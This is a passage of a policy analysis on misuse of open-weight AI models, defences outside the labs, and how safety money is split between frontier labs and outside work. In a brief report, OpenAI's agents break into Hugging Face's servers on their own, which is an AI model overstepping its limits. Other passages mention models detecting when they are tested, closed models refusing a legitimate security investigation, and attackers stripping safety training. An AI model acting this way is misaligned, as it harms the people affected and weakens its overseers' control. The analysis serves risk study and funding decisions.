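Gomes's main argument is that companies and governments that can't get open-weight models legally will use unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers that nobody supervises. He is particularly concerned about poorer countries, which cannot train their own models and would become more dependent on a few foreign companies. This is a serious drawback of restriction. The argument is weaker for gangs, because they already work where nobody supervises them. Gomes also thinks restriction would do less harm if governments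 subsidised supervised access to good models, which would serve honest users and leave others little excuse for avoiding supervision.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose something between a ban and free release, in which most models would stay open. If a model was too risky for that but useful to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank give data only to approved users. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

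Their proposal controls who gets the weights in the first place, because weights can't be recalled. Its weak point is vetted downloads, since anyone can get the model if one approved researcher leaks the file or has it stolen. A sandbox is safer but would rule out some of the research that needs full access. The proposal also depends on other developers following the same standard, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want government testing institutes to agree on common thresholds, which was slow even before the disputes of 2026.

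The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an incentive for American labs to publish more open-weight models. The labs want an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal responds to China's lead, and the evaluation would add a check that most open-weight models do not get now.

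The plan's weakness is that it would produce more releases that nobody can undo. A regular schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was due. The plan could draw businesses away from Chinese models, but a gang would use whichever model worked best, regardless of where it was made. The plan would reduce misuse only if the evaluations included serious tampering tests and other developers adopted them too.

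Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba's Qwen family alone is the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. The United States can't order Alibaba or Z.ai to test their models, but the companies and the Chinese government have their own reasons to want such tests, since criminals can use the same weights against Chinese banks and hospitals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls the management of open-weight risk an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. Z.ai helped write a framework that recommends tampering tests, which is a good sign, but the framework is voluntary and leaves the final decision to a company that wants to publish its model.

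## Which defences do not depend on the developer?

A bank can stop a suspicious payment and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whether or not the criminal used AI. Defences like these still work after a developer has published a dangerous model, but they take time to set up. Closed models usually reach a new ability before open-weight models do, which gives defenders some warning of what to prepare for.

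### A limited time to prepare

The policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She doubts that governments can permanently keep an ability away from criminals, because it becomes much cheaper to reproduce once one company has achieved it. She welcomes measures that slow the spread, but mainly as a way to gain time.

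A defence is ready in time if

$$D < L + F$$

where $D$ is the time it takes to put the defence in place, $L$ is the lag, and $F$ is how long before the first closed model reached the ability people saw it coming. If a defence takes a year and the lag is six months, work has to start six months before any model has the ability. Toner wants to increase $L$ by delaying open releases and $F$ by forecasting better. To help with forecasting, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that AI testing institutes exchange information with specialist bodies, such as the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. But $L$ can also drop to zero without warning, for example if somebody finds a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

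In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort defences by the point at which they interrupt the harm. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. Defence stops the attempt from succeeding, for instance by requiring a colleague's approval to open a sensitive file. Remedy limits the damage after a theft, for instance because the company had planted false documents among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any of them works well. They also warn that adaptation can be slow, as it was with smoking, which took decades to decline after people knew it was harmful.

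### Repairing software before attackers can use it

Bernardi and colleagues suggested that the newest AI systems could prevent break-ins by finding and repairing software flaws faster than widely available systems could exploit them. Anthropic began trying this in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) points out that attackers can never use those flaws again. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

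Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on a few unpaid maintainers even though companies everywhere build it into their products. The figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
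| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so it had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws. Some of the other 4,147 were already known, but Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report many of the rest.

Maintainers had repaired 6% of the reported flaws by June (97 of 1,596), according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and 12% by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without announcing it, which may explain part of the difference.

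Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34, and 19 of those described no vulnerability. Valid reports are a burden too. The OpenSSL project's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

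Companies repair flaws faster when they own the code. Anthropic says customers of its security tool used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own software. This suggests that defenders are short of people to check and write repairs, so an even better model would not help them much by itself.

### The race to install the repair

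A repair protects only people who install it. Tuskira, a security company, estimates that this takes three to five months from the first private report, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). That would just fit into the four to seven months that AISI measured for the lag in cyber skills. Other figures are less encouraging. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites a study in which companies took 358 days to fix half the flaws in software components they had obtained from others. If they fixed them at a steady rate, the share left after $t$ days would be

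$$2^{-t/358}$$

which is 79% after four months and 67% after seven. Most of the flaws would still be there when an open-weight model caught up.

A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do something similar with Firefox for about half that. The lag therefore protects people best while a flaw is secret. Once the repair is public, they may have only hours or days to install it. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), a Red Hat executive said that America's 500 largest companies take over 40 days on average to fix a critical flaw.

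Some software never gets repaired. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites connected household devices and industrial equipment, which owners rarely update or can't easily modify. No plausible lag is long enough to protect these. Owners can disconnect them from the internet, replace them, or prepare for a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and practising how to restart an electricity grid, which would help after any attack or accident.

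All this costs far more than finding the flaws. IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in one common component, which 285,000 business applications might contain. They estimated that fixing each application separately would take 20 hours and cost $2,500 per application, or 5.7 million hours and $712.5 million in total. The two companies have announced a $5 billion repair programme with 20,000 engineers. They sell software and support, so they have an interest in a large estimate, but even a tenth of the cost would be too much for many small organisations.

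### Screening, stockpiles and early warning in biology

Someone planning a biological attack needs materials as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works even if the attacker's AI model gives perfect advice. Under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, it counts as avoidance because it blocks the harm before anyone has made a weapon.

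Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but coverage is incomplete. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, and Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded that executive order in January 2025. If one supplier refuses an order, a group can try another supplier, so a few careless suppliers can undo much of the benefit. The main drawback is the staff time and delay when an honest researcher's order looks suspicious. Screening probably deters some attackers, but this is hard to measure because a group that expects a refusal may never place an order.

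Protective equipment works later, by reducing the number of people who catch a disease. Respirators protect against many airborne diseases, so a government can stockpile them without guessing which disease an attacker will choose. At an illustrative $30 each, reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, plus storage and replacements.

Early detection gives a government more time to hand them out. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means responding when there are an eighth as many cases. The benefit in a real outbreak would depend on whether the monitoring covered the right place and whether officials acted on an uncertain signal.

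Toner also suggests a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. These take years to develop. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approvals.

The time to prepare may already have run out for some abilities. Toner thought in 2025 that this period had begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, and OpenAI started treating a closed model as High in biology that July. If the lag in biology is the same as in cybersecurity, open-weight models would have caught up with that model between November 2025 and February 2026. No developer appears to have published a test that would settle whether they did. The 2026 trial with novices suggests that most beginners still fail at practical laboratory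 work, which gives society some time beyond the lag, though less against a group with a trained biologist.

### Fraud and abuse images

A fraud gang can use a local model to write convincing messages in any language, but it still needs the victim's bank to send the money. The bank can check whether the payment is unusual for the customer, whether the recipient's name matches the account, and whether other customers have reported the recipient. None of these checks depends on who or what wrote the message. British banks began introducing name checks in 2020. Checks on bank transfers do not stop payments in cash or cryptocurrency.

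Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case from the company that makes the model, but it shows that a bank can still catch this kind of fraud at the payment stage.

Payment checks delay some honest customers. Suppose that 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and that a check stops 80 of them but delays 0.5% of honest payments. The bank would delay about 5,000 honest payments, or roughly 62 for each fraud it stops. These numbers are made up, but a bank faces this trade-off whenever fraud is rare. It can reduce the delays by checking only large payments to new recipients, but criminals can respond by asking for smaller amounts.

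Identity checks can also stop a criminal from opening an account to receive stolen money. AI-generated faces and voices weaken any check that relies on a video or a phone call, but a bank can read the chip in a passport or call the customer back on a number it already holds. An employer can also call back on a known number before it pays an invoice. The call takes a few minutes and should work against a cloned voice, but staff have to make it even when someone who sounds like their boss tells them to hurry.

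Abuse images are harder to defend against because open-weight image generators can already make them, and someone who does so at home doesn't need a bank, a supplier or a website. Platforms can intervene only when the person shares the images. They compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but a newly generated image won't match until someone finds and reports it. Classifiers can look for new images, but they make more mistakes and people have to review the results. Neither method works on a private disk, so the police depend on informants, seized devices and traces left by sharing. Detection can limit an image's spread, but a real child whose face appears in it has already been harmed.

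### What defenders gain from open weights

Defenders can use open-weight models too, and the best-documented example is Hugging Face's response to an attack in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the attacker had done. Closed models blocked this work, and Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

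Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it estimates would usually take days. It did so without sending the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the records outside the company. The refusals matter more than the exact time saved, because a defender can't wait for an appeal during an attack.

The company recommends having a capable local model ready before an emergency, and says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Vetted access is another option. The Record reports that OpenAI later let Hugging Face use its models without the filters. An organisation could arrange this in advance, but a small hospital may not know that it needs to. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe says developers should give their best models to as many defenders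 as possible, including students and volunteers. But wider access would give criminals more chances to pose as defenders.

Running a local model is fairly affordable. At the illustrative rate of $3 per chip per hour, a ten-hour investigation on an eight-chip server would cost $240. The organisation would also need someone who can set up the model and interpret its findings.

### One gap against many steps

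Defenders have an old complaint that an attacker needs only one gap, while they must close every one. Suppose that a network has $n$ flaws and an attacker has an independent chance $p$ of finding and exploiting each. The chance that at least one attempt works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a network has 40 flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of exploiting each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 87%. If the defender repairs 30 of them, the chance is still 40%. So the objection holds for getting into a network, and it is strongest where old equipment has gaps that nobody can close.

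The attacker's advantage is weaker once they are inside. AISI's simulated attack on a company had 32 steps. If each step carried a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker would have only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. The defender needs to detect only one step, provided that somebody responds to the alarm. Good logs and a second login check help against flaws nobody has found yet, and they don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time.

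Biology has a similar turning point. Before releasing a contagious disease, an attacker has to get the materials and complete a long series of laboratory tasks, and one refusal or mistake may stop the plan. After the release, defenders have to protect everyone, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to put screening first, even though stockpiles help against more kinds of outbreak.

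Banks can check every payment, so they can stop some frauds even when a gang targets thousands of people. Each fraud that succeeds costs a victim some money but doesn't bring down the banking system, so reducing the number is worthwhile even if some get through. The objection that an attacker needs only one success applies better to abuse images, because each image can harm someone and their makers don't have to pass through a common checkpoint.

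### What has been measured

Software repair has the best data, but the data measure repaired flaws, not prevented attacks. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that reported flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited did not grow from a year earlier. Defenders may have repaired the important flaws first, or attackers may have had enough old flaws to use or no interest in the kind that AI was finding. The figures cover only the first months of Project Glasswing, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were available. Security researchers told NPR that companies with closed models may still be ahead of attackers with open-weight ones. That fits the figures but doesn't prove that early access caused the gap between reported and exploited flaws.

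The evidence for the other defences is thinner. Hugging Face's investigation and the stopped bank transfer are single successes, with no count of similar cases that went wrong. DNA screening, stockpiles and early detection rest on sound reasoning about how an attack or outbreak unfolds, but nobody has shown how much they would reduce harm from a group using an open-weight model.

Banks could get better evidence fairly cheaply. They handle millions of payments, so they could introduce a new check for a random half of customers and compare losses between the two halves. Biological attacks are too rare for this kind of comparison, but a government could send DNA suppliers test orders that ought to raise concern and count how many the suppliers refuse.

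## How much safety money should go to the frontier labs?

Outside defences and research on tamper resistance compete for donations and public funds with lab-focused safety spending, which is the money and computation used to make the frontier labs' own models and services safe, whoever pays for it. Nobody publishes accounts that show how the total is divided. The labs release a few figures, mostly about computing or staff time, and the main figure for outside grants comes from a blog.

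### What the labs disclose

Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, is the source of the often-repeated figure that the company devotes 6% of its research computation to safety. The figure is the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work in one sample week in July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and gives alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

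Anthropic considers both figures conservative because, when work helped safety and ability equally, it counted that work as ability work. It also acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that computing is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people's expertise. But a single week may not be typical. A large training run that started that Monday would lower the safety share even if nobody had cut safety work. Anthropic also did the counting itself, although it plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these.

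The 6% is not a share of Anthropic's budget. The company's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public does not disclose what it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A rough conversion is still possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If 6% of that was for safety, the amount was

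$$0.06 \times \$5.93\text{ billion} \approx \$356\text{ million}$$

in six months, or about $710 million a year. This could be well off. The sample week fell just after the half-year ended, internal use includes more than research, and the sum leaves out salaries. It does suggest that Anthropic's safety computing costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, with much of the growth coming after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. But a percentage increase doesn't show how many workweeks OpenAI started from, so it can't be converted into a share of the company's research or an amount of money.

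Another approach is to count what the labs publish. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, uses a language model to estimate from each publication's title whether it concerns safety. It cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with the other labs, because adding a paper to an index differs from putting a post on a company's front page. Counting titles is also a poor guide to cost, since a short paper on a new training method may have needed more computing than ten on evaluation.

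### What outside funders spend

A 2026 essay on AI philanthropy in the blog The Counterfactual puts the grants of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team at $140 million "last year", presumably 2025. Coefficient Giving is a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. If that figure and the estimate for Anthropic are both roughly right, Anthropic spends about five times as much per year on safety computing as the team gives in grants. Some of those grants may also count as lab-focused spending, since a foundation-funded nonprofit that studies how to stop Claude from deceiving its users is making a lab's model safer.

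According to the same essay, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a stake in OpenAI, holds $180 billion in equity. That figure doesn't measure how much the foundation gives away. If it sold 1% of its shares, it could donate $1.8 billion, almost 13 times Coefficient Giving's reported total. But its wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it has a financial reason to avoid grants that would hurt the company. These figures come from a blogger and have not been checked against the funders' own accounts.

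Three other amounts are also unchecked: the OpenAI Foundation's actual safety grants, the budget of the British government's Alignment Project (which supports alignment research outside the labs), and spending on research into safeguards for open-weight models. Individual safeguard projects can be cheap, though. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than $10,000 of computing. Training the models to test it on cost far more, but still very little by a frontier lab's standards.

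### Why alignment does not stop a malicious operator

In its narrow sense, alignment means making a model do what its operator wants. An aligned model doesn't lie about its progress, cheat on a task or pursue its own aims. This protects the operator from the model. An aligned model operated by an extortion gang will attack a hospital if told to.

Better alignment could make a model more useful to the gang. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss failed in simulated networks partly because it misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. A model that followed instructions more closely might make fewer of these mistakes, which would help a criminal as much as any other user.

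Some researchers use the word more broadly, to include giving a model values that lead it to refuse harmful requests from anyone. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution for this purpose. Such values can stop a malicious customer who has no access to the weights, but the user of an open-weight model can change its values. Nobody has shown that values are harder to remove than a habit of refusing.

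*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, applies this point to Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Amodei's main protections against misuse are Claude's constitution, filters that block answers about biological weapons, and Anthropic's control over who can use the model. The essay objects that all three assume bad actors won't have the weights, and that Amodei never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. The objection is correct about misuse. It applies less to Amodei's proposals for keeping Claude itself under control, which don't depend on what people do with other models.

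### Which lab spending works on published weights

Lab-focused spending covers very different kinds of work, and some of it helps after another developer publishes a capable model.

| What the lab pays for | Does it reduce misuse of downloaded models? |
|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | No, because the user can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | No, because the user can switch them off |
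| Account checks and monitoring | Not directly, because no company can see the use |
| Data filtering | Yes, if developers of open-weight models adopt it |
| Tests that simulate tampering | Yes, if a bad result can delay or stop a release |
| Security against theft and copying | Perhaps, by lengthening the lag |
| Early access for defenders | Yes, because a repaired flaw stays repaired |

Anthropic has not published a breakdown of its 6% along these lines, so the share that carries over to open-weight models is unknown. The figure covers research computing, so it presumably leaves out the filters that run on customers' requests.

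A frontier lab could contribute most by working on data filtering. Small research teams have shown that filtering can work, but Casper and colleagues describe problems that appear at full scale. Training data come in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and then have to retrain the model from scratch. It is also unclear whether a large model could work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that pass the filter.

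A frontier lab trains models of this size anyway. If it published what it had removed from the training data, what that cost, and how the model performed after malicious fine-tuning, Alibaba or Mistral could copy the method without paying for the failed attempts. They might still decline, because filtering would cost them money and mostly benefit people who will never be their customers. Even if it costs only 1% of a training run, that is $1 million on a $100 million run, and the model may also lose some useful abilities.

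Evaluation methods spread more easily, because another developer can use them without changing how it trains. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gave other companies a method for simulating an attacker, and Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI cites the study. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model may detect when it is being tested, which limits what the company can learn about the model's safety. A solution would also help a government institute that tests a Chinese open-weight model.

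Security at the labs affects how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the thief would have no lag, and neither would anyone else if the thief posted the files. Copying a model by training on its answers is slower and harder to detect. Companies can't monitor a model once it's downloaded, but they can notice a customer who collects millions of answers and close the account. How much this lengthens the lag depends on how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying, which American officials and the developers disagree about.

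### An illustrative comparison

A simple model shows how much each kind of protection could matter. Suppose that a closed model gains some dangerous ability today, and that an open-weight model matches it after $L$ months. Over a period of $T$ months, the harm is

$$H = \left[L(1-s) + (T-L)(1-r)\right](1-d)$$

Here $s$ is the share of misuse that the closed model's safeguards stop, $r$ is the share that tamper resistance stops once open-weight models have the ability, and $d$ is the share of the remaining harm that outside defences prevent. One unit of harm is one month of misuse with no protection.

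The values below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the period is 24 months and the lag is 4 months, which is about Epoch AI's average for general ability. If closed safeguards stop 90% of misuse and the other protections stop none, the harm is $4 \times 0.1 + 20 = 20.4$.

| Change | Harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | – |
| Closed safeguards stop 99% instead of 90% | 20.04 | 0.36 |
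| Tamper resistance stops 20% instead of none | 16.4 | 4.0 |
| Outside defences prevent 20% instead of none | 16.32 | 4.08 |
| The lag is 6 months instead of 4 | 18.6 | 1.8 |

Even perfect safeguards on the closed model would leave 20 units of harm, because attackers spend the last 20 months using downloaded models. A modest improvement in tamper resistance or outside defences would prevent about eleven times as much harm as blocking 90% of the misuse that still gets past the closed model's safeguards.

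The existing safeguards are still worth having. If the lab dropped them, $s$ would fall to zero and the harm would rise from 20.4 to 24. Under these assumptions, past spending on closed safeguards prevents 3.6 units of harm, but further spending would prevent only another 0.36. The second figure matters more to a funder deciding where the next dollar goes.

Lengthening the lag reduces harm only if the closed model's safeguards are better than the open model's. Each extra month moves one month of misuse from downloaded models to a closed model, which reduces harm by $(s-r)(1-d)$, or 0.9 units here. If the closed model had no working safeguards, delaying the open one would achieve nothing, so a budget for lengthening the lag should also include some money for closed-model safeguards.

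### What the comparison leaves out

The table does not include costs. If an improvement in closed safeguards costs less than 9% as much as the improvement in tamper resistance, it is the better buy despite its small effect. That could easily happen, because a lab might raise $s$ by improving a filter it already runs, while nobody knows how to raise $r$ to 20% at any price. Attackers can choose among equally capable models, so one good defence barely changes $r$ until every comparable model has something like it. Raising $d$ to 20% across all kinds of misuse would also take far more than one grant.

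The formula also treats every month of misuse as equally harmful, but a new ability may be most dangerous when it first appears, before anyone has prepared. If each month of misuse during the lag does $w$ times as much harm as a later month, the better closed safeguards prevent $0.36w$ units, which equals the benefit of tamper resistance when $w$ is about 11. An elevenfold difference seems unlikely for most fraud. It is easier to imagine for an AI that can suddenly find serious flaws in widely used software, because defenders can repair many of them during the lag.

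Many attackers also can't run the newest open-weight models. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are further behind the frontier than open-weight models in general, so the lag for someone limited to that hardware might be 10 months. Better closed safeguards would then prevent 0.9 units, and tamper resistance would prevent 2.8. Closed safeguards therefore matter more against lone beginners than against a mid-tier actor that can rent a server. A criminal service that ran a large altered model for paying customers would remove much of this difference.

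The assumption that favours moving money out of the labs most is that everyone switches to open weights as soon as they catch up. Most publicly known cases of criminal and terrorist use involve closed models, even though people could have downloaded alternatives. Let $q$ be the share of misuse that stays on closed models after the lag. With no outside defences, the harm becomes

$$L(1-s) + (T-L)\left[q(1-s) + (1-q)(1-r)\right]$$

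If half of the misuse stays on closed models, better closed safeguards prevent 1.26 units and tamper resistance prevents 2.0. The two are equal when about 63% stays. Anyone who thinks most criminals will keep using ChatGPT and Claude therefore has a good reason to favour spending on closed safeguards.

But $q$ probably falls as $s$ rises. People who get useful answers from a closed model have little reason to leave it, and most of the public record dates from a time when closed models often gave them such answers. If safeguards stopped 99% of misuse, misusers would have little reason to stay. Organised groups would find it easiest to switch to open-weight models, so they would be the most likely to respond to spending on closed-model safeguards by switching rather than stopping.

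Tighter safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack. This would lower $d$ in the formula. If outside defences were preventing 20% of harm, a drop to 18.6% would cancel the benefit of raising $s$ from 90% to 99%. The cost of better filters should therefore include the cost of arranging access for vetted defenders.

### The case for spending at the labs

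New dangers usually appear first in closed models, and the labs that build them are best placed to notice. They have the unreleased model, the people who trained it and the computing power for long tests. An outside group given the same money might have to wait for access. Without the labs' tests, society would also get less warning before open-weight models gained the same abilities.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027", goes further. In an exchange quoted in the February essay, he says that around early 2028 an open-weight model might match a frontier model from early 2027. He expects governments and companies to control much more capable systems by then, which could find a terrorist group building a biological weapon or limit the damage from the weapon. He says he isn't confident of this. If he is right, keeping the leading systems safe matters far more than anything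 a gang does with a year-old model.

The essay replies that this plan requires monitoring people who use open models worldwide, including in countries that wouldn't cooperate. Amodei himself warns against large-scale AI surveillance. Timing is also a problem, because models already give some help with biology and the systems meant to catch attackers don't exist yet. The reply is persuasive for the next few years. Much of the harm also doesn't require attackers to outmatch frontier models. A gang only has to get past the defences of a hospital that runs old software, and the hospital may get no benefit from a much better model in someone else's data centre.

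Loss of control is a separate risk, in which a lab's own systems act against its wishes. It happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without a criminal directing them. Stronger DNA screening or tamper-resistant weights would not have addressed the cause, which lay inside OpenAI.

The labs use agents on a scale that makes this risk hard to dismiss. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to Soni. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000. Many of these were presumably harmless or false alarms. Business Today reports that a separate system passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The lab that runs the agents is the obvious candidate to pay for this work.

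None of this makes lab spending effective against misuse of downloaded models. A funder may reasonably decide that loss of control is the greater danger and give most of its money to that. It should then defend the grants on those grounds, and not also count them as protection against criminals with open weights. The essay adds that good control inside Anthropic doesn't prevent loss of control in open-weight agents that other people run. The labs' methods may spread well to honest companies running such agents, because they want to know when an agent is misbehaving. A gang may want to know that too, so the same tools could make its attacks more reliable.

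Frontier labs' safety methods have spread before, and most leading open-weight models now have the kind of safety training those labs developed. But attackers can easily undo that training, so a funder can't assume that a method will be useful on public weights just because other developers have copied it.

### Could anyone else use the money?

The Counterfactual argues that research outside the labs can't absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It estimates that the field has 30 to 60 grantmakers. If three investigators at Coefficient Giving really handled $140 million a year, each was responsible for about $47 million. Doubling that budget without hiring anyone might mean approving weaker projects or missing good ones.

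The essay also quotes evidence that this limit can be raised. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says his team tripled its staff in a year, roughly tripled its grants, and thinks the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. This is the team's view of its own work, but it suggests that the shortage is partly one of grantmakers, whom a funder can train and hire. The supply of researchers can grow too. According to The Counterfactual, most senior researchers at the labs earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so $100 million would employ 100 to 200 of them for a year if they were willing to move.

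The limit applies mainly to research. Paying programmers to repair open-source software, buying respirators or improving payment checks at small banks takes money and organisation but very few AI experts. A $300 million stockpile of respirators would cost more than twice what Coefficient Giving's technical team reportedly gave in a year. A funder that knows only AI researchers will struggle to judge these projects and may conclude that no good ones exist.

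The Counterfactual proposes spending the first billions on media campaigns and politics, because without laws "every technical safety advance is effectively optional". It notes that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a group that lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. The argument applies even more strongly to open-weight developers, who have few commercial reasons to run a tampering test. But American lobbying can't compel Z.ai or Alibaba to do anything, so it is better suited to getting rules for American developers than to changing what a gang can download.

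Most safety spending focused on the labs is the labs' own money, which philanthropists cannot redirect. Anthropic says in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. If Anthropic cut its safety work, the freed computing power would probably go to building the next model, and none of it would go to outside defenders such as DNA suppliers. Someone who thinks outside defences get too little money therefore has no reason to want the labs to spend less on safety.

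A donation to a rich lab may add little to its safety work. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, so a $10 million grant would have added about 0.05%. The company needs good filters and account checks anyway, to satisfy customers and governments and to avoid scandals. A donor who pays for them may only free the company's own money for something else.

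### What to ask of a grant

For a funder concerned with misuse, the value of a grant per dollar is roughly

$$V = \frac{p \times a \times (1-f) \times B}{C}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the work succeeds, $a$ is how widely people adopt it, $f$ is the chance that somebody else would have paid for it, $B$ is the harm it would prevent if everyone adopted it, and $C$ is its cost.

Suppose two projects cost the same. One improves a frontier lab's filters. It has an 80% chance of success and the lab will certainly use it, but there is a 90% chance the lab would have paid for it anyway. With $B$ at 0.36 units, as in the earlier example, its value, $p \times a \times (1-f) \times B$, is 0.029. The other project is an outside defence with a 50% chance of success. Only a tenth of the organisations that need it will adopt it, and there is a 20% chance someone else would have paid for it. With $B$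 at 4.08, its value is 0.163, more than five times as high.

If the lab would never have paid for the filter, the filter's value is 0.288 and the order reverses. These inputs are all invented, but the example shows which facts a funder should look for. Whether a lab would pay for its own safeguards matters more here than the project's technical quality, and the lab's past spending is better evidence of that willingness than its application.

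When funding work on open weights, a funder should look most closely at whether developers will adopt the results. Before paying for a new way to filter data, the funder could ask for a written commitment from at least one developer of capable open-weight models to try it. For tamper resistance, $a$ should reflect how easily attackers can switch to an undefended model, and it may be close to zero at first. The funder could still support early research on the chance that tamper resistance becomes cheap enough for everyone to use, but should state that this is the reason for the grant.

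Independent testing should be part of the budget. A grant for a tamper-resistant model might set aside a fifth of the money for a separate team that tries to break it, and withhold the last payment until that team publishes its results. Defences outside the labs need different measures, such as how many flaws maintainers have repaired or how many suspicious test orders DNA suppliers have refused. These measures and the test results don't show how much harm a grant prevented, but they can reveal a failure early enough for the funder to stop paying.

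None of this implies a fixed percentage for the labs. A funder mainly worried about loss of control might reasonably put most of its money into work on the labs' systems. A funder mainly worried about gangs and extremists with downloaded models should by default give wealthy labs nothing for closed-model refusals, filters or account checks, which the labs can afford and have their own reasons to fund. It could make an exception for security that measurably delays copying, or for work that a lab would otherwise keep private. For example, it could offer a lab $5 million to test data filtering on a large model, and pay most of it only after the lab publishes the method, the cost and the results of an outside attempt to restore what the filter removed.
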